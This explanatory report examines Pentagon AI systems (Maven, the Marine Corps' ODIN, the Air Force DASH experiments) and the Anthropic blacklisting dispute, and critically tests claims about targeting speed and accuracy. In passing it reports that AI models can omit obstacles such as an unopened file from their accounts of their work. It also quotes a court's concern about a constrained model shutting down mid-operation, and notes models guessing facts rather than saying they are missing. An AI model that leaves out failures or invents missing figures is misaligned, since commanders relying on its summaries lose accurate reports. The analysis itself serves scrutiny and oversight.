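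The companies' arrangement with the Pentagon broke down that year. Anthropic's contract terms restricted the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted the contract to permit any lawful use, and Anthropic refused. In early March the Pentagon formally declared the company and its products a supply chain risk, as Fortune (2026) reported. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

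Anthropic sued, and in August a federal judge ruled the designation illegal, according to Prior (2026), in *Federal Court Strikes Down Pentagon AI Ban, Clearing Path For Palantir*. But the Pentagon had relied on two laws, and the second case was before another court. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. The majority gave weight to the concern that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. Anthropic said it was considering an appeal to the full court.

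Replacing Claude took months. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, according to Scientific American, and a Marine Corps colonel told Janes on 20 March that the Corps' version of Maven would not use Claude. But Stanley said in March that just starting the change would take more than a month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Anthropic's products were still in use in the war with Iran at the time.

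In September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, said that Maven had switched from Anthropic's models "months ago", although about a tenth of the military's classified AI work had not. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him saying that Maven's users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT better than Anthropic's models and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. In October, Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said the Pentagon was using models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with openly available ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron. People who build applications choose among these models, according to Stan (2026), in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*.

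Michael said relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. He has a point, since one supplier's outage or one broken contract could affect every user at once. Using several models creates a smaller problem, because two headquarters whose assistants run on different models can receive different summaries when they ask the same question about the same data. The advantages Michael mentioned were speed and user preference, which don't show whether the new models summarise a day's reports more accurately than Claude did.

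### More users and more kinds of data

In May 2024 the Army awarded Palantir a five-year, $480 million contract to expand Maven from a limited number of operators to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or a field such as transport. By May 2025 Maven had more than 20,000 users, and the Pentagon had raised the contract ceiling above $1 billion. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports figures from James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, of about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September. Every US combatant command now uses Maven.

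Palantir claims that the number of users has doubled every six months for more than two years. At that rate, 20,000 users in May 2025 would become about 50,000 by January 2026, which matches Mazol's figure, and about 127,000 by late September. Growth may therefore have slowed a little, though "more than 100,000" is too vague to be sure.

These totals also don't show how often people use the software, since they may include both an officer who consults it all day and one who opened an account and never went back to it. The Marine Corps published a more useful number before a training summit in August 2026, when it said about 5,500 Marines had used Maven in the previous month.

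Since 1 October 2026, a new licence has allowed every Marine command and organisation, including the reserves, to use Maven on any network its people can access. The previous licence covered only certain units, and only on the military's secret-level network. The Corps had already moved its situation reports into a Maven application. The Army is also adding Maven to its command training, according to Stenson (2026) in *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*.

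Maven began as a link between intelligence and operations, but Stanley told a cybersecurity conference in Washington that the Pentagon is adding data on unit readiness, supply chains and budgets to the map, as Defense One reports. The war with Iran had shown that planners needed a better view of their munitions over the next 90 days.

This could help with the slow resupply that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco described. A planner could see in advance that a proposed week of strikes would use up the stock of a particular missile. But this depends on accurate stock figures, and the artillery's logistics reports have a poor reputation. A wrong stock figure is also harder to notice than a wrong box, because there is no picture to compare it with.

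For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon has requested a combined $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, a separate platform for managing battles. The money is meant to advance a larger plan to connect the sensors and headquarters of all the services and key allies. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in April 2025 that the Pentagon had no framework to guide that plan and was not tracking progress towards specific goals. It also found that the services were duplicating one another's work and that restrictive data rules were hindering the plan.

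### Who says it is faster

Nearly all the figures for Maven's speed come from people who built it, bought it or used to run it. Sankar said in October 2026 that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. Assuming ten working days of eight hours each, that would be a reduction from 4,000 hours of work to four.

An unnamed NGA official gave Manson much smaller numbers. The official said computer vision makes targeting ten times faster and language models add a fivefold increase, or about fifty times in all if the two are multiplied. Sankar compared labour and the official compared speed, so both could be true, but neither explained how anyone had measured the gains.

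Four hours for 1,000 strikes leaves about 14 seconds for each. That is enough time to accept a plan the software has prepared, but hardly enough to open the image, let alone look for a second source. Other people may well check the targets beforehand, in which case their hours should be included in the comparison.

Stanley's claim is more modest and easier to believe. According to Defense One, he told the Washington conference that commanders who used to wait hours for new satellite images now receive them in minutes with the detections already marked. Software can plausibly save that much time by moving files and drawing boxes. He gave no figure for how accurate the detections are.

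CSIS, which has no stake in the sale, goes beyond its evidence in concluding that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". It cites no error rate for the detections and no comparison of decisions made with and without the software. The public measure it finds most striking is about staff numbers and comes from an outside assessment of the Army's 2023 and 2024 Scarlet Dragon exercises.

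## The Scarlet Dragon exercises: 20 people compared with 2,000

The staffing comparison comes from Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a CSET study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps helped develop Maven in its Scarlet Dragon exercises. Probasco writes that the corps matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war, "widely viewed as the most efficient in U.S. military history". The corps needed roughly 20 people in its cell, while the 2003 cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

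Probasco gives no footnote for the claim and doesn't say in which exercise the corps achieved this, who measured it, or whether "performance" meant speed, the number of targets or something else. She was writing about how the military and its suppliers built the software, and she thought it inappropriate to publish operational details, so an unpublished measurement may exist.

Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. The corps shared data from Maven under an agreement with CSET and Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, which had worked on the early platform. This gave the team unusually good access, but the figure probably came from the corps itself.

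### From an inflatable tank to three exercises a year

The series began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise in the basement of the corps's headquarters, according to the U.S. Department of War. Brigadier General John Cogbill, then the corps's deputy commander, said at a conference in August 2024 that the first exercises dealt only with finding possible targets and passing them digitally to a weapon (MeriTalk, 2024).

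In the first live round, an algorithm searched commercial satellite images for an inflatable tank in the open on the corps's base in North Carolina. The system sent the target to a Marine missile unit, which struck it. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes Cogbill as saying the "digital target pass" took 743 minutes in 2020 and less than one minute by 2024.

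Later exercises covered more of the targeting process. Soldiers look for possible targets, identify and locate them, discard those they may not lawfully attack, rank the rest, assign them to firing units and shoot. They start with simple simulations and finish with live fire at practice targets. In the 2023 exercise, US Central Command became the first combatant command to be the main participant, according to DefenseScoop's *XVIII Airborne Corps other units test their data prowess at Scarlet Dragon* (2023). Army personnel found targets with the software and passed them on for Air Force aircraft to strike, as the U.S. Army's *Data-centric exercise showcases joint capabilities, lethality* describes.

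The exercise now takes place three times a year. The December 2025 round tested drones and defences against them, and used Maven to share the targeting data (St Clair, 2025, *Scarlet Dragon links military, industry to test artificial intelligence for warfighters*).

### A new version every 90 days

Developers worked in 90-day cycles of building, testing, feedback and release, timed to fit the exercises. Company engineers sat with the soldiers, taught them the software and noted what frustrated them. The programme sometimes gave several companies the same task to compare their approaches. Probasco confirmed that 21 companies took part, and some of her interviewees thought as many as 70 did.

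Soldiers recalled noticing that an algorithm performed worse when the weather changed. They told the developers, who improved it. Operators also switched off algorithms when they saw accuracy drop. People with strong automation bias would be unlikely to do this, but the operators could react only to errors they noticed.

The corps also took this way of working into a real war in February 2022, when it sent people to help US European Command set up a targeting cell to support Ukraine. In Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), the journalist Katrina Manson says the AI "wasn't adapted to Ukraine or to snow or to tanks". The team gathered more satellite images and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight on the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv, and the software began to find things.

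By then Scarlet Dragon had been running for more than a year. Its first target had been a tank in North Carolina, but that exercise had evidently not prepared the software to find tanks in a Ukrainian winter. The quick retraining reflects well on the corps's methods, but it depended on having a large, visible column to train on.

### Who the 2,000 were

The 2003 cell worked inside the Combined Air Operations Center, the headquarters in Saudi Arabia that ran the air war. Orban gives the size of the cell as 25 people in *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*, a US Air Force account from that war. The whole centre had 1,966 staff on 21 March 2003, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Operation IRAQI FREEDOM* (2003), a statistical summary.

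The 2,000 were therefore probably the staff of the entire headquarters. The numbers don't match exactly, because Probasco wrote "more than", but "benefitted from" would fit a small cell supported by a large headquarters.

Later versions of the claim are less careful. Army Times reported that the corps had managed "the same workload" with 20 soldiers, although Probasco had not compared workloads. Whitworth, speaking as director of the NGA, said the corps's team could "match and even exceed" the 2003 performance (*VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, 2025). He offered only the same two staff numbers as evidence.

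| | Iraq, 2003 | Scarlet Dragon |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting cell | 25 people | About 20 people |
| Wider staff | 1,966 in the whole air operations centre | No total in Probasco's study |
| Output | 156 missions against time-sensitive targets and 686 against other mobile or important ones, in 30 days | No total in Probasco's study |
| Targets | Iraqi leaders, suspected weapons of mass destruction, terrorists and mobile forces | Simulated targets, then practice targets under live fire |
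| Reported speed | Support for special forces within two to three minutes in some cases | Target pass in under one minute by 2024 |

Most of the 1,966 people did other work, including managing refuelling and transport flights, keeping aircraft clear of friendly missiles, and running search and rescue. A fair comparison would be between 25 people and 20, or between 1,966 people and the 20 plus everyone they relied on, such as satellite operators, firing units and the companies maintaining the algorithms.

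The 2003 cell carried out 842 missions in 720 hours, or slightly more than one an hour. If the corps matched that number, 20 people with good software could plausibly have done it, but 25 people had already done it with the software of 2003. If the corps matched the speed, the two times in the table still cover different steps, because Cogbill timed the transfer of a target, while the 2003 officer described getting support to troops who had asked for it. The 743 minutes of 2020 are also a poor baseline, since they come from the first attempt at a new method and were far slower than the best responses in Iraq 17 years earlier.

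Maven may still save a lot of labour, because it replaces much manual work and, as Probasco notes, gives Army fire-support staff easy access to satellite data. But these reasons don't justify expecting a saving of 99%.

### Practice targets and real ones

Colonel Joe O'Callaghan led the corps's work on AI targeting. After the October 2021 exercise, he said AI had made target identification more accurate and shortened a decision from perhaps five hours to one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In DOD Experiments, Target Identification Gets Faster, More Accurate With AI*. The programme also hired a company, MORSE, to test the software continuously, but Probasco reports none of its results.

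Accuracy is easiest to measure in an exercise, because the organisers know what every target is. They can count the targets the cell missed and the objects it wrongly selected. Reporting both counts alongside the number of staff would make the comparison much more useful.

Even then, a good score would be weak evidence of how the software would perform against an enemy who is trying to fool it. Probasco does not mention decoys, jamming or civilians near the practice targets. In 2020 the algorithm succeeded by finding an inflatable tank. Armies use inflatable tanks in war to draw fire, so the same detection could lead a commander to waste a missile. A targeting exercise could include farm trailers and school buses, much as Fogarty wanted airliner-like drones in naval exercises.

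The Iraq cell is also a doubtful standard for correctness, because a cell can be fast and efficient while acting on bad intelligence. Of its 156 time-sensitive missions, 102 were against suspected weapons of mass destruction, and investigators who searched Iraq after the invasion found no stockpiles of them. Some of those missions may still have hit missile launchers or other equipment in the same category.

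*Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting* (Stutz, 2003) describes how that cell had to estimate the likely harm to civilians before each strike and choose a weapon that would reduce it. It is unclear from Probasco's account whether the corps's 20 people did equivalent work.

In his 2025 speech, Whitworth said nothing in targeting was more vital than distinguishing combatants from non-combatants. He then said the best measure of a year's progress was how quickly the models reached a conclusion, and reported that their delay had fallen by 80%. That measure doesn't account for accuracy, so a model that mistakes a trailer for a gun would count as improved if it made the same mistake faster.

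There is little evidence from actual operations, and it is not encouraging. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the casualty-monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early US use of AI in Somalia reduced civilian harm. Harm increased after the AI was introduced, though this may have had other causes, and the early software was much simpler than today's Maven.

### Tenfold and fivefold

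The unnamed NGA official's estimates of tenfold and fivefold gains are now repeated with specific numbers of targets. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them. CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times what had been possible before the software.

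These figures imply about 100 targets a day without Maven, 1,000 with it and 5,000 once it had language models. The tenfold and fivefold increases are the same as in the other accounts, so the accounts may all repeat one estimate.

CSIS gives no source for the old limit of 100, and records from 2003 make it look low. The U.S. Air Force counted about 19,900 aim points struck in 30 days, or roughly 660 a day, 14 years before Project Maven began. One target can have several aim points, so counts of aim points and targets are not directly comparable. About 15,600 of the aim points came from close air support and from attacks within assigned areas. Without those, the average is about 140 a day. The first day in Iran was 1.5 or 7 times the 2003 average, depending on which figure is the better match. A first day is also likely to be unusually busy, because planners can prepare targets for months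 beforehand.

Whitworth reported the most recent exercise result. He said that in one unit's targeting cell, the time from detecting a target to engaging it had fallen from hours to minutes. He did not name the unit or the exercise, and he gave no error rate.

### Seventy-two seconds each

Probasco reports that Army leaders hope Maven will let units make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, which she defines as choosing and dismissing targets. That rate would mean one decision every 3.6 seconds. If 20 people shared the work equally and never paused, each would have 72 seconds per decision, or 36 if a second person had to check every one.

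Many decisions could be easy, though. If the cell dismissed 900 objects in 20 seconds each, it would have nine minutes of one person's time for each of the other 100. That is enough to open the original image and look for a second source. This works only if the quick dismissals are right and the staff use the nine minutes for those checks.

Manson told GZERO Media about an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first but came to trust it, and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why it had flagged each target. She thinks the pace is making people less able to check what they approve.

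Slower review need not take an enormous staff. If a headquarters spent half an hour reviewing each of 1,000 targets a day, the work would take 500 hours, or 63 people on eight-hour shifts. If Maven really lets 20 people do the work of 2,000, the headquarters could assign two independent reviewers to every target and still need over 1,800 fewer people.

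## The Marine Corps moves its situation reports into Maven

Situation reports involve more people than small targeting cells like those in Scarlet Dragon, because every unit in a military sends them. Since 7 July 2026, all US Marine Corps units have had to file their operational situation reports through the Operational Data Integration Nexus (ODIN), an application inside Maven.

The U.S. Marine Corps' *ANNOUNCEMENT OF THE OPERATIONAL DATA INTEGRATION NEXUS (ODIN)* (2026), a message signed on 22 June, is the governing order and applies to the whole Corps, including the reserves. Commanders had to activate their Maven licences and name key staff to do the same. Detailed instructions were to follow in a separate task order.

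An older order, MCO 3000.2J, sets the requirements for the situation reports and stays in force until its replacement, MCO 3000.2K, comes out. The Corps was still drafting the replacement in June, so Marines were due to start using ODIN under rules written for the previous process.

The order keeps after-action reviews separate, although Military Times reported that ODIN would also replace the manual process for them. Active units still send after-action reports to the Corps' training command within 30 days. Units also send command chronologies, their official histories, to the History Division as PDFs with a signed cover page.

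Urgent news also has its own reporting channel. Semper Admin, an unofficial guide to Marine Corps paperwork, gives a limit of 15 minutes for reporting events of national interest and 30 minutes for other serious incidents. An out-of-date figure in ODIN therefore shouldn't delay news of a crashed aircraft, but it could mislead a headquarters about whether a battalion has the fuel, trucks and people for its next task.

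### From paragraphs to fields

In a press release, the U.S. Marine Corps (2026) describes the old process as "document-centric". Each unit wrote a narrative report, and each headquarters above it combined the reports it received into a new one. With ODIN, Marines enter structured data, and the software fills in some of it from official databases. AI then combines the entries on a dashboard.

| | Narrative reports | ODIN, as the Corps describes it |
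|---|---|---|
| What a unit supplies | Written paragraphs | Structured entries, partly filled in from databases |
| Who combines the reports | Staff at each level | Software |
| What the commander sees | A document | A dashboard of personnel, equipment and supplies |
| When it changes | When the next report arrives | Continuously |
| How neighbouring units see it | Through copies or their shared headquarters | Directly |

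A platoon commander might write, "Three of our four trucks are running, but one is overheating and I would not send it up the coast road." In a structured report, this might become "Trucks: 3 of 4". Software can total such entries from a hundred platoons more easily than it can extract the same numbers from differently worded paragraphs. But the report would lose the advice about the coast road unless the form had a place for it. The Corps' announcements don't describe the form, which may well include a box for remarks.

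The press release and the order are also vague about what the AI does. Adding up trucks takes only arithmetic. AI might help match records that describe the same equipment in different words, but the press release mentions only "actionable insights". The order lists "custom report generation" among ODIN's functions, which could mean anything from exporting a table to drafting text, and neither document says that ODIN writes prose.

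### What the Corps expects to gain

Lieutenant General Jay Bargeron, who authorised the change, said ODIN "returns valuable time to our commanders". The Corps has not published how many hours the old or new reports take. The change will probably save some time, because staff will no longer have to retype what lower units wrote. How much time a company saves depends on how many fields the databases fill, since a lieutenant who used to write one paragraph may take longer to fill in 40 boxes.

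The Corps also promises information in nearly real time. In a slow version of the old process, a company might write its report at 16:00, the battalion merge it at 17:00, the regiment at 18:00 and the division at 19:00. The division's information would be three hours old on arrival and 27 hours old just before the next day's report. If ODIN shows the company's entry to the division immediately, it removes the three-hour delay, but the information will still be up to 24 hours old unless a person or a database updates the entry more than once a day.

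Another promised gain is that neighbouring units can see one another's data. A battalion short of mortar rounds could see that the next battalion has plenty without going through the regiment. This may be the most useful change in practice, since narrative reports mostly went up the chain of command. The press release also contains a broader promise of "a state of collective consciousness across the force".

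It also calls ODIN the future "single source of truth" for operational data. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that copies of the same information at different headquarters came to differ, and a single source would fix that. But it would also make errors harder to notice, because there would be no second copy to compare with a wrong entry.

There appears to be no public account of how ODIN has worked since July. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) covers the wider licence that took effect on 1 October, but not the quality or speed of the situation reports. The 5,500 Marines who used Maven in the month before the August summit may have used it for things other than these reports.

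The October licence extended coverage to Marine Forces Reserve almost three months after the reserves were supposed to start reporting through ODIN. Some reserve units may already have had accounts through another headquarters. Any units without accounts either kept using the old method for a while or did not appear on the dashboard.

### Old figures and silent units

The examples that follow are illustrations of how this kind of reporting can mislead. None describes a known fault in ODIN.

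At 07:00 a battalion has 38,000 litres of fuel and is using 2,000 litres an hour. It enters the figure and then loses its connection. At noon it has 28,000 litres left, but the dashboard still shows 38,000. The page may be marked "updated 12:00", because nine other battalions have sent new figures and the software has recalculated the total, but this battalion's figure is five hours old. A planner who relies on that figure will think the battalion can keep going for 19 hours when it has fuel for 14.

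Marine units routinely lose their connections. In an April article by Vincent (2026), the Corps' AI lead presented AI on local machines as a way to keep making decisions when bandwidth or connectivity fails near the front, although such machines often run smaller, less capable models. A local model might help the cut-off battalion manage its own fuel, but it would not give the division a count of how much was left.

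If a paper report is missing, somebody will call at 19:15 to ask where it is. If a dashboard carries the last figure forward, the commander can't tell whether the battalion sent nothing because nothing changed, because its staff were busy, because the radio failed or because the enemy destroyed its command post. In the last two cases, the figure is most likely to be wrong and the commander most needs to know.

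### Wrong databases and missing doubts

According to the press release, ODIN draws on unnamed "authoritative databases." A separate message, the U.S. Marine Corps' *ANNOUNCEMENT OF ENTERPRISE ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE, DATA, AND SOFTWARE INFORMATION RESOURCE MANUAL*, offers shared data on manpower, readiness, logistics and finance for AI and software projects, so these data are plausible sources for ODIN.

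An "authoritative" database is one the Corps treats as the official record, but it can still be wrong. If a mechanic finds a cracked axle on Monday and opens the repair order on Thursday, the database lists the truck as fit to drive for those three days. Under the old system, a company commander who had walked past the truck might have left it out of his count. When the count is filled in automatically, he has to notice that a number he did not enter is wrong and correct it.

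Errors also come from combining individually correct records. Suppose a battalion lends a platoon of 40 to its neighbour. The personnel database lists the platoon under its home battalion, while the neighbour enters it by hand among the troops it commands. The division's total then counts the platoon twice and is 40 too high. To prevent this, someone has to set one definition of "personnel" for the whole Corps, just as Maven's data model needs a definition of a vehicle.

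Doubt is harder to record in a form field than the sighting of a truck. In the earlier example of the vehicle under the trees, a careless clerk left the operator's words "I think" out of one message. A form with no field for doubt would leave it out of every message. But a form could also do better than the clerk if it made the operator choose between "confirmed" and "possible" before sending.

The reasons behind a figure also matter. Two battalions may both report 70% of their vehicles working, but one is waiting for tyres that arrive tomorrow and the other has worn out its engines. A commander who sees only the figures would treat the battalions alike, though by the end of the week the first might be at 95% and the second at 50%.

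### How one failing unit can disappear in an average

Take ten units whose readiness is the share of their equipment in working order. Nine are at 90% and one is at 10%. The average is:

(9 × 90% + 10%) ÷ 10 = 82%

If the dashboard turns green at 80%, the group shows green. Ten units all at 82% would produce the same display, though a commander would want to respond to them quite differently.

How much this matters depends on what the tenth unit does. The other nine may be able to cover for it if all ten are similar infantry companies. But if it is the engineer company with the only bridging equipment, and the plan requires crossing a river, the 82% is almost no help in judging whether the plan will work.

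Summarising units by colour can hide more than averaging does. Suppose a regiment has three battalions of three companies each, and every headquarters shows green when at least two of its three subordinate units are green. If two battalions have two green companies each and the third has none, the first two battalions show green, and so does the regiment. The division sees a healthy regiment even though five of its nine companies are red and each headquarters applied the same reasonable-looking rule.

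The information on all nine companies may still be available by clicking on the regiment, but a busy officer who sees a green square has little reason to click.

### Handwritten reports go wrong too

Defenders of automated reporting can fairly reply that staff officers did all of this long before ODIN. They copied yesterday's figure into today's report when a unit didn't answer, and wrote "readiness remains good overall" when one unit in ten was weak. The Vincennes reported a false altitude more than nine hours after the shooting, although the ship's own tapes had the correct one.

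Narrative reports also let each headquarters soften bad news. A company might write that it cannot move, the battalion that the company has difficulty moving, and the regiment that there are "some mobility challenges". The division avoids this if it receives the company's own entry unaltered.

The company can still overstate its readiness. It may have more reason to, because the division now sees its red square within minutes, possibly before the company commander has had time to fix the problem. A company at 78%, just below a threshold, also has an obvious temptation to count one doubtful truck as working.

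The reply seems right about routine quantities such as fuel, ammunition and vehicles, where the old reports had a bad reputation and software can copy a number more reliably than a tired lieutenant. It is weaker for judgments, such as whether a battalion can attack tomorrow. That depends on sleep, morale, training and how much the battalion's commander trusts the new company captain, and much of this information appeared only in the written paragraphs of the old reports.

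### Reports written by language models

A dashboard copies and adds up figures, whereas a language model selects what to mention and how to word it, and can make mistakes that a spreadsheet would not. Maven gives its users access to language models, so a staff could use one to draft a report even if ODIN itself never does.

The Marine Corps' 2026 guidance on generative AI warns that output may be inaccurate, biased or incomplete, according to Semper Admin. It tells users to verify all output before official use and holds them accountable for the result. For a summary of 200 unit reports, full verification means reading all of them. At two minutes each, that takes six hours and 40 minutes, which is about what the summary was supposed to save. Most people will probably check a few sentences against their sources, which won't reveal a report that the model left out.

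Leading models still make things up, some far more often than others. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second among the models tested for factual accuracy. At maximum effort, it still gave a wrong answer, rather than no answer, to 59% of the questions it did not get right. In late October, Artificial Analysis measured rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

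The test measures how well models recall facts, but a model that summarises reports is given the reports, so the percentages can't serve as error rates for military summaries. They are more relevant when information is missing. If one battalion's fuel figure is missing, a useful assistant writes "not reported", while a model that tends to guess may be more likely to supply a number. The Pentagon now uses models from both OpenAI and Google, so the choice of model may matter to a commander who doesn't know which one wrote his summary.

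OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* provides some of the best recent evidence on omissions. It reports that in two tests its new models failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file, more often than the previous model did. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding tool, substantially reduced the problem. The tests did not involve military tasks, but a model asked to summarize ten battalion reports for a staff officer could similarly cover only nine without mentioning that the tenth file wouldn't open.

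Summarizing a summary loses more detail. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it explained that its models had previously condensed their own notes during long jobs, and that each round could drop details such as why a fix had failed. OpenAI addressed this by letting the model keep running notes and search the earlier material. Situation reports are condensed in a similar way at battalion, regiment and division. If each level kept 80% of the important details, which is an invented figure, about half would be left after three. Human staffs also lose details this way, and a model that goes back to the original reports each time could do better than they do.

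The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already sends out intelligence that no person has touched. Its director, Whitworth, said in June 2025 that the agency puts a standard label on these products, "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* quotes him saying that combat commanders, the defense secretary and the president need to know this so that they can ask further questions. The label also shows which steps the machine did, such as whether it analysed the image or only distributed the product. Whitworth did not say that language models write these products, many of which may contain little prose because they deal with imagery and maps.

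The label is useful because it shows the president that a machine made the product, but it doesn't show whether the product is right. The label is also lost if an officer pastes a single line from the product into a briefing slide. Whitworth himself said that for targeting, warning and the safety of navigation, a person may need to double-check the model.

### Data age, sources and the commander's own words

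Several of these problems have simple fixes. A dashboard can show the age of each figure instead of the age of the page, and grey out a figure once it is too old. The limit should depend on what the figure measures. Yesterday's fuel level is nearly useless to a moving battalion, while last week's count of qualified drivers is probably fine. Units can enter "no change" when nothing has changed, so that an empty field always means somebody should call. The screen can also show "1 of 10 units below 80%" beside the 82% and name the unit.

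Links to sources help officers check both numbers and text. An officer who doubts the truck count should be able to open the entries behind it and see which came from a database and which from a person. When a language model writes a summary, links from each sentence let officers find invented claims, and a list of the reports it did not use would reveal many omissions. Ordinary software should compile that list by comparing the files received with the files cited, because a model that omitted a report from the summary may also omit it from the list.

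The Corps already has a precedent for adding commanders' judgment to calculated ratings. In its separate system for monthly readiness, every report must include the commander's own assessment and remarks, according to Semper Admin's *MCO 3000.13B*, an unofficial summary of the order. Commanders may override a calculated rating but must give written reasons, and inspectors look for overrides without them. A battalion commander whose equipment is at 90% can therefore report that his unit isn't ready and explain why.

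Those monthly reports could also be used to check ODIN. If a commander rates his battalion unready while the dashboard has shown it green for three weeks, one of the two is wrong. The check would be weaker for personnel, because the readiness system takes those figures from the Corps' personnel database. If ODIN uses the same database, any error in it will appear in both systems.

A written assessment need not take much time. If ten battalion commanders each spent five minutes a day writing three sentences, the total would be 50 minutes a day. It would still be manual work, though, and the press release promises "a definitive end to manual, document-centric reporting". MCO 3000.2K would be the natural place to require the assessment.

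## The US Air Force's DASH experiments with machine-written plans

A dashboard like ODIN shows commanders what resources they have. The US Air Force has been testing software that proposes how to use them, in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Three rounds in 2025 compared the software with military planners. Nearly all the results come from the officers who ran the experiments.

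Most participants are air battle managers, who follow a battle on radar screens and direct aircraft. They meet the software companies in an unclassified office in downtown Las Vegas. The Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS) team, which works on the Air Force's future command network, leads the experiments. It has divided command and control into 52 decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), and each 2025 round dealt with one small part of the process.

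According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* (2025), the battle managers first fight a simulated battle with their usual tools while the companies watch. Over two weeks the companies write software to help them, and the battle managers try it in similar battles.

The manual run always comes first, so by the final run the battle managers have practised on similar problems and helped to design the tool. Some of the improvement may therefore come from their experience rather than the software. Comparing two new crews at the end, one with the software and one without, would separate the two effects.

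### The first round, in April 2025

Four companies and a military coding team built software for American and Canadian battle managers. The software had to work out which actions towards an object, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it, were possible, permissible and desirable.

Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the ABMS team at the time, gave the results to Deb Henley, an Air Force public affairs writer. Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that the average decision time fell by a factor of seven. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. Cannon said its errors were "on par with human error".

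If he meant an equal error rate, three times as many valid solutions would come with three times as many invalid ones. A crew that used to produce 10 good solutions and 2 bad ones would now have to sort through 30 good and 6 bad.

### The second round: ten plans in eight seconds

In July 2025, six companies and a military team built tools to match weapons to targets. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that a single attack may need weapons on two aircraft, a supporting intelligence aircraft and a data link. For each task, the software produced a ranked list of options, often with reasons.

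Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the ABMS team, later told reporters that staff had produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools had produced ten in "roughly eight seconds", according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

The software's speed advantage depends on the measure used. In total time, it was 120 times as fast, taking eight seconds rather than sixteen minutes. Per plan, it was 400 times as fast, which is the figure Breaking Defense used. But Colonel John Ohlund, who had taken over the ABMS team, told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations only 16 times faster. He did not explain his figure, which may include steps that the eight seconds leave out.

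Claude also said that the machine plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Days earlier, Henley had written in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance".

Both statements can be true, because people also make bad plans. Suppose 30% of plans are bad, whoever writes them. The staff's three plans would include about one bad plan, and the software's ten would include three. A general reading the software's list would see more bad plans than usual, even though the error rate was the same.

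The two statements leave different impressions, and Claude's is more useful to a commander. "On par" could describe excellent or poor work, because neither Claude nor Henley gave the human error rate. Claude belonged to the team that ran the experiment, so he had no obvious reason to play down its results.

People and machines with equal error rates can also make different kinds of error. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026) argue in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* that AI systems can match people on average and still fail in ways that people would not. An experienced officer may know which mistakes a tired lieutenant tends to make, but not which ones to expect from the software.

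### An infrared weapon on a cloudy day

Claude said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software might, for example, choose an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. Cloud can block the infrared signal, so the weapon may never detect its target.

Software could produce such a plan by looking for a weapon that can destroy the target, an aircraft that can carry the weapon, and enough time and fuel to get there. The infrared weapon meets all these requirements. If the program lacks data on cloud cover, or a rule connecting cloud to infrared sensors, it can't detect the problem and may rank the plan first.

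That appears to be roughly what happened. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, whose squadron hosted the experiments, told DefenseScoop that some results were inaccurate because the Air Force had not supplied weather variables. A person would consider the weather without being asked. Mohan also mentioned tools that failed to recognise a particular message, which he took as a sign that the Air Force could organise its data better.

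Errors of this kind are hard to spot because everything in the plan is real. If a language model invents a missile, somebody will probably notice that the Air Force doesn't own it, but to reject a real missile that won't work in cloudy weather, the reader has to know how its sensor works and remember to check the forecast.

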